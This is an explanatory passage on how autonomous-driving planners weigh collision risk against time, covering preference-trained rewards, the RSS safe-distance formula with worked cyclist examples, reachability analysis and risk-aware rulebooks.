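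In one scene, a cyclist approaches from the left and the best-rated trajectories continue at a moderate speed. A model that planned to go much more slowly lost points for excessive caution, which a flat collision penalty alone cannot penalize.

Training on these ratings appears to improve the score. Poutine used the rating score as its reward and reached 7.99, while AutoVLA, whose reward was closeness to the human driver's path, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues credit the reward for most of the difference in how much the two systems gained from reinforcement learning, although the systems also used different training data. A year later, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) listed scores of 7.84 and 7.86 among the ten best published results. All these scores are within half a point of each other, which is less than the deduction for one unnecessary stop.

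Human ratings take time, so some researchers generate the preferences automatically. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes VL-DPO, a method that uses a vision-language model to choose between trajectories. The survey warns that such training works only to the extent that the comparisons reflect what people prefer. The planner in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives its preferences from rule-based scores, so the designers' weights determine which trajectory counts as preferred.

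The cost weights also depend on whose preferences engineers use. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a controller that adjusts its cost weights to a passenger's emotional state. It assumes that the passenger prefers trips with a higher average emotion score. The tests used simulated passengers. A real passenger who dislikes waiting could cause the car to wait less for cyclists, whose emotions the controller does not measure.

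### Safe distances

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, replaces the collision cost with minimum distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in 2017, a year after their work on rare crashes. They argue that a car that keeps these distances, and responds correctly when it loses them, will not cause a collision as long as everyone else behaves within assumed limits. For a car behind another road user, the minimum distance is:

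d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f is the speed of the road user in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the road user in front brakes as hard as possible, at b_max, while the car behind accelerates at rate a during its response time, ρ, and then brakes at only b_min.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h behind a cyclist at 20 km/h. The table uses invented but plausible assumptions.

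| Assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Response time 0.5 s, acceleration 2 m/s², car brakes at 4 m/s², cyclist brakes at 5 m/s² | 32 m |
| Same, but response time 1 s | 43 m |
| Same as the first row, but car brakes at 6 m/s² | 23 m |
| Same as the first row, but cyclist falls and stops at once | 35 m |

The formula doesn't account for injuries. Replacing the cyclist with a car that can brake at 8 m/s² would give a minimum distance of 33 m, slightly more than for the cyclist in the first row, even though a collision would hurt the cyclist much more than the car's occupants.

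A similar simplified rule would let the car make the left turn only if the cyclist cannot reach the crossing point within the four seconds the turn takes. Engineers then have to assume how hard she can accelerate. The table shows, for different assumptions, how far she could travel in that time and whether the car would turn if she were 30 metres away. The last column gives the collision cost at which an expected-cost planner would require the same margin, if waiting costs 1 and her arrival time has a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds.

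| Assumed maximum acceleration | Distance covered in 4 s | Decision at 30 m | Equivalent collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m/s² | 29.4 m | Turns | 1,700 |
| 1.0 m/s² | 30.2 m | Waits | 6,300 |
| 1.1 m/s² | 31.0 m | Waits | 27,000 |
| 1.2 m/s² | 31.8 m | Waits | 130,000 |

Raising the assumed acceleration from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s² has the same effect on this turn as multiplying the cost of hitting the cyclist by about 20. An engineer could at least measure how hard cyclists accelerate. But some riders will exceed any limit low enough to let the car turn, so someone has to decide how many riders the limit may exclude.

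The cyclist's reaction time also matters. If the rule assumes that she will notice the turning car within one second and then brake at 3 m/s², she can stop in about 13 metres. The car could then turn when she is 14 metres, or 2.5 seconds, from the crossing point, forcing her to brake hard even though she has right of way. RSS therefore needs priority rules as well as distances, and those rules determine how much she must do to avoid a crash.

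### States from which a crash can follow

Reachability analysis replaces formulas for particular manoeuvres with a general calculation. It works backwards from a collision to find every combination of position and speed from which the car might be unable to avoid crashing. Noronha and Oh applied the method to a car and a cyclist in a study they completed in 2020 and posted in 2026.

They described the state at each moment by the distance between the car and the cyclist along the road, the distance between them sideways, and their relative speed. Coming within one metre of the cyclist counted as a collision. They treated the encounter as a game in which the car does its best to avoid a collision and the cyclist does whatever makes one most likely. A state has a positive value if the car can still avoid a collision. Otherwise, its value is zero or negative and it counts as unsafe.

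A car that never entered an unsafe state would be extremely cautious, and Noronha and Oh point out that it might stay where it is and never reach its destination. They therefore multiplied the safety value by a weight and used the result as part of the reward for a reinforcement learning program that also had to reach its goal quickly. Like a collision cost, the weight sets how much safety the car gives up to save time.

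They also wanted to narrow down what the cyclist might do and reflect how comfortable she would feel near the car, so they trained a network to separate safe states from dangerous ones. With this network, the program also counted it as dangerous for the car to be about two metres from a cyclist who was riding faster than the car. But the network's labels came from the reachability calculation itself, supplemented with artificial examples, and not from asking cyclists how they felt.

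The table shows the results for the 60 encounters. The earlier method, on which Noronha and Oh built, left out the cyclist's comfort.

| Driver | Share of states that were unsafe | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 39.0% | 253 s |
| Earlier method | 36.8% | 199 s |
| Noronha and Oh's method | 31.6% | 233 s |

Their program was therefore faster than the human drivers and less often in an unsafe state. It had an advantage on safety because training rewarded it for high values on the same scale that defined unsafe states. None of the three hit a cyclist. A strict ban on unsafe states would have prohibited more than a third of what the human drivers did without a collision, which suggests that ordinary driving depends heavily on cyclists not making the most dangerous move available to them.

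### Ranking what the car may hit

Gerdes and Thornton proposed a priority ordering in 2015. The car should first avoid pedestrians and cyclists. It should then avoid other vehicles unless that would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and avoid objects unless that would mean hitting a person or a vehicle. With this ordering, engineers have to decide which collision is worse, but not how many times worse.

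Goodall objects that such an ordering ignores probability. Suppose that staying in its lane gives the car a 0.001% chance of hitting a cyclist, and swerving removes that risk but has a 50% chance of causing a head-on crash with another car. Under a strict ordering, the car swerves. With the invented costs of 20,000 and 2,000, the expected cost is 0.2 for staying in the lane and 1,000 for swerving. In the left turn, a strict ordering would make the car wait for any cyclist who had any chance of reaching the junction in time, even if the car behind would probably hit it when it stopped.

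A newer design, the risk-aware rulebook, addresses this by giving each rule a threshold. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) treats every risk below the threshold as equally acceptable, so the car can choose between such risks using the next rule in the ordering. If the threshold for hitting a cyclist were 0.01%, the car in Goodall's case would stay in its lane.

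In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The top rule is to avoid hitting them, and the severity of a collision is measured by the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping comes next, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort. Some pedestrians cross only if they see the car slow down, because they think it is yielding to them.

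| Action | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Severity if one does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 |
| Move over by 1 m | 0.1% | 0 |

If engineers accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed. If they accept less than that, it stops, or moves over if they allow it to leave its lane by a metre. If they consider only the worst case and accept a severity of up to 200, it slows down gently, although that has the highest expected severity of the four manoeuvres. The order of the rules is the same in every case. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every choice of risk measure and threshold.

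The thresholds also solve only part of Goodall's problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.01% and every available action exceeds it. If one action has a 0.020% chance of hitting the cyclist and another has a 0.019% chance, the rulebook ranks the second higher, even if it is 50% likely to cause a crash with a car. A planner with collision costs would weigh the risk to the cyclist against the risk of the car crash.

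*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) tests the idea on a simulated car that has to merge between two others. Its rules, in order of priority, are to avoid a collision, not make the driver behind brake hard, keep a reasonable gap, and keep the ride comfortable. The planner compares trajectories in 200 simulated versions of the traffic, including some in which the other drivers do not respond. Within 22 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to run the simulations, it found a trajectory that satisfied every rule except comfort.

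The thresholds in this test are set by hand. The car's overlap with another vehicle may average up to 1.5 centimetres across the worst 5% of simulations. The worst 5% of 200 simulations is ten, so the car would still pass if just one of the 200 ended in a crash, with an overlap of 15 centimetres. This limit does not depend on how fast the vehicles are moving when they touch. The driver behind may have to brake at an average of up to 2.75 m/s² across the worst 10% of simulations.

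Wongpiromsarn suggests that future systems could learn the rules, thresholds and priorities from expert drivers or from observed safety outcomes, but data from either source would include few crashes.
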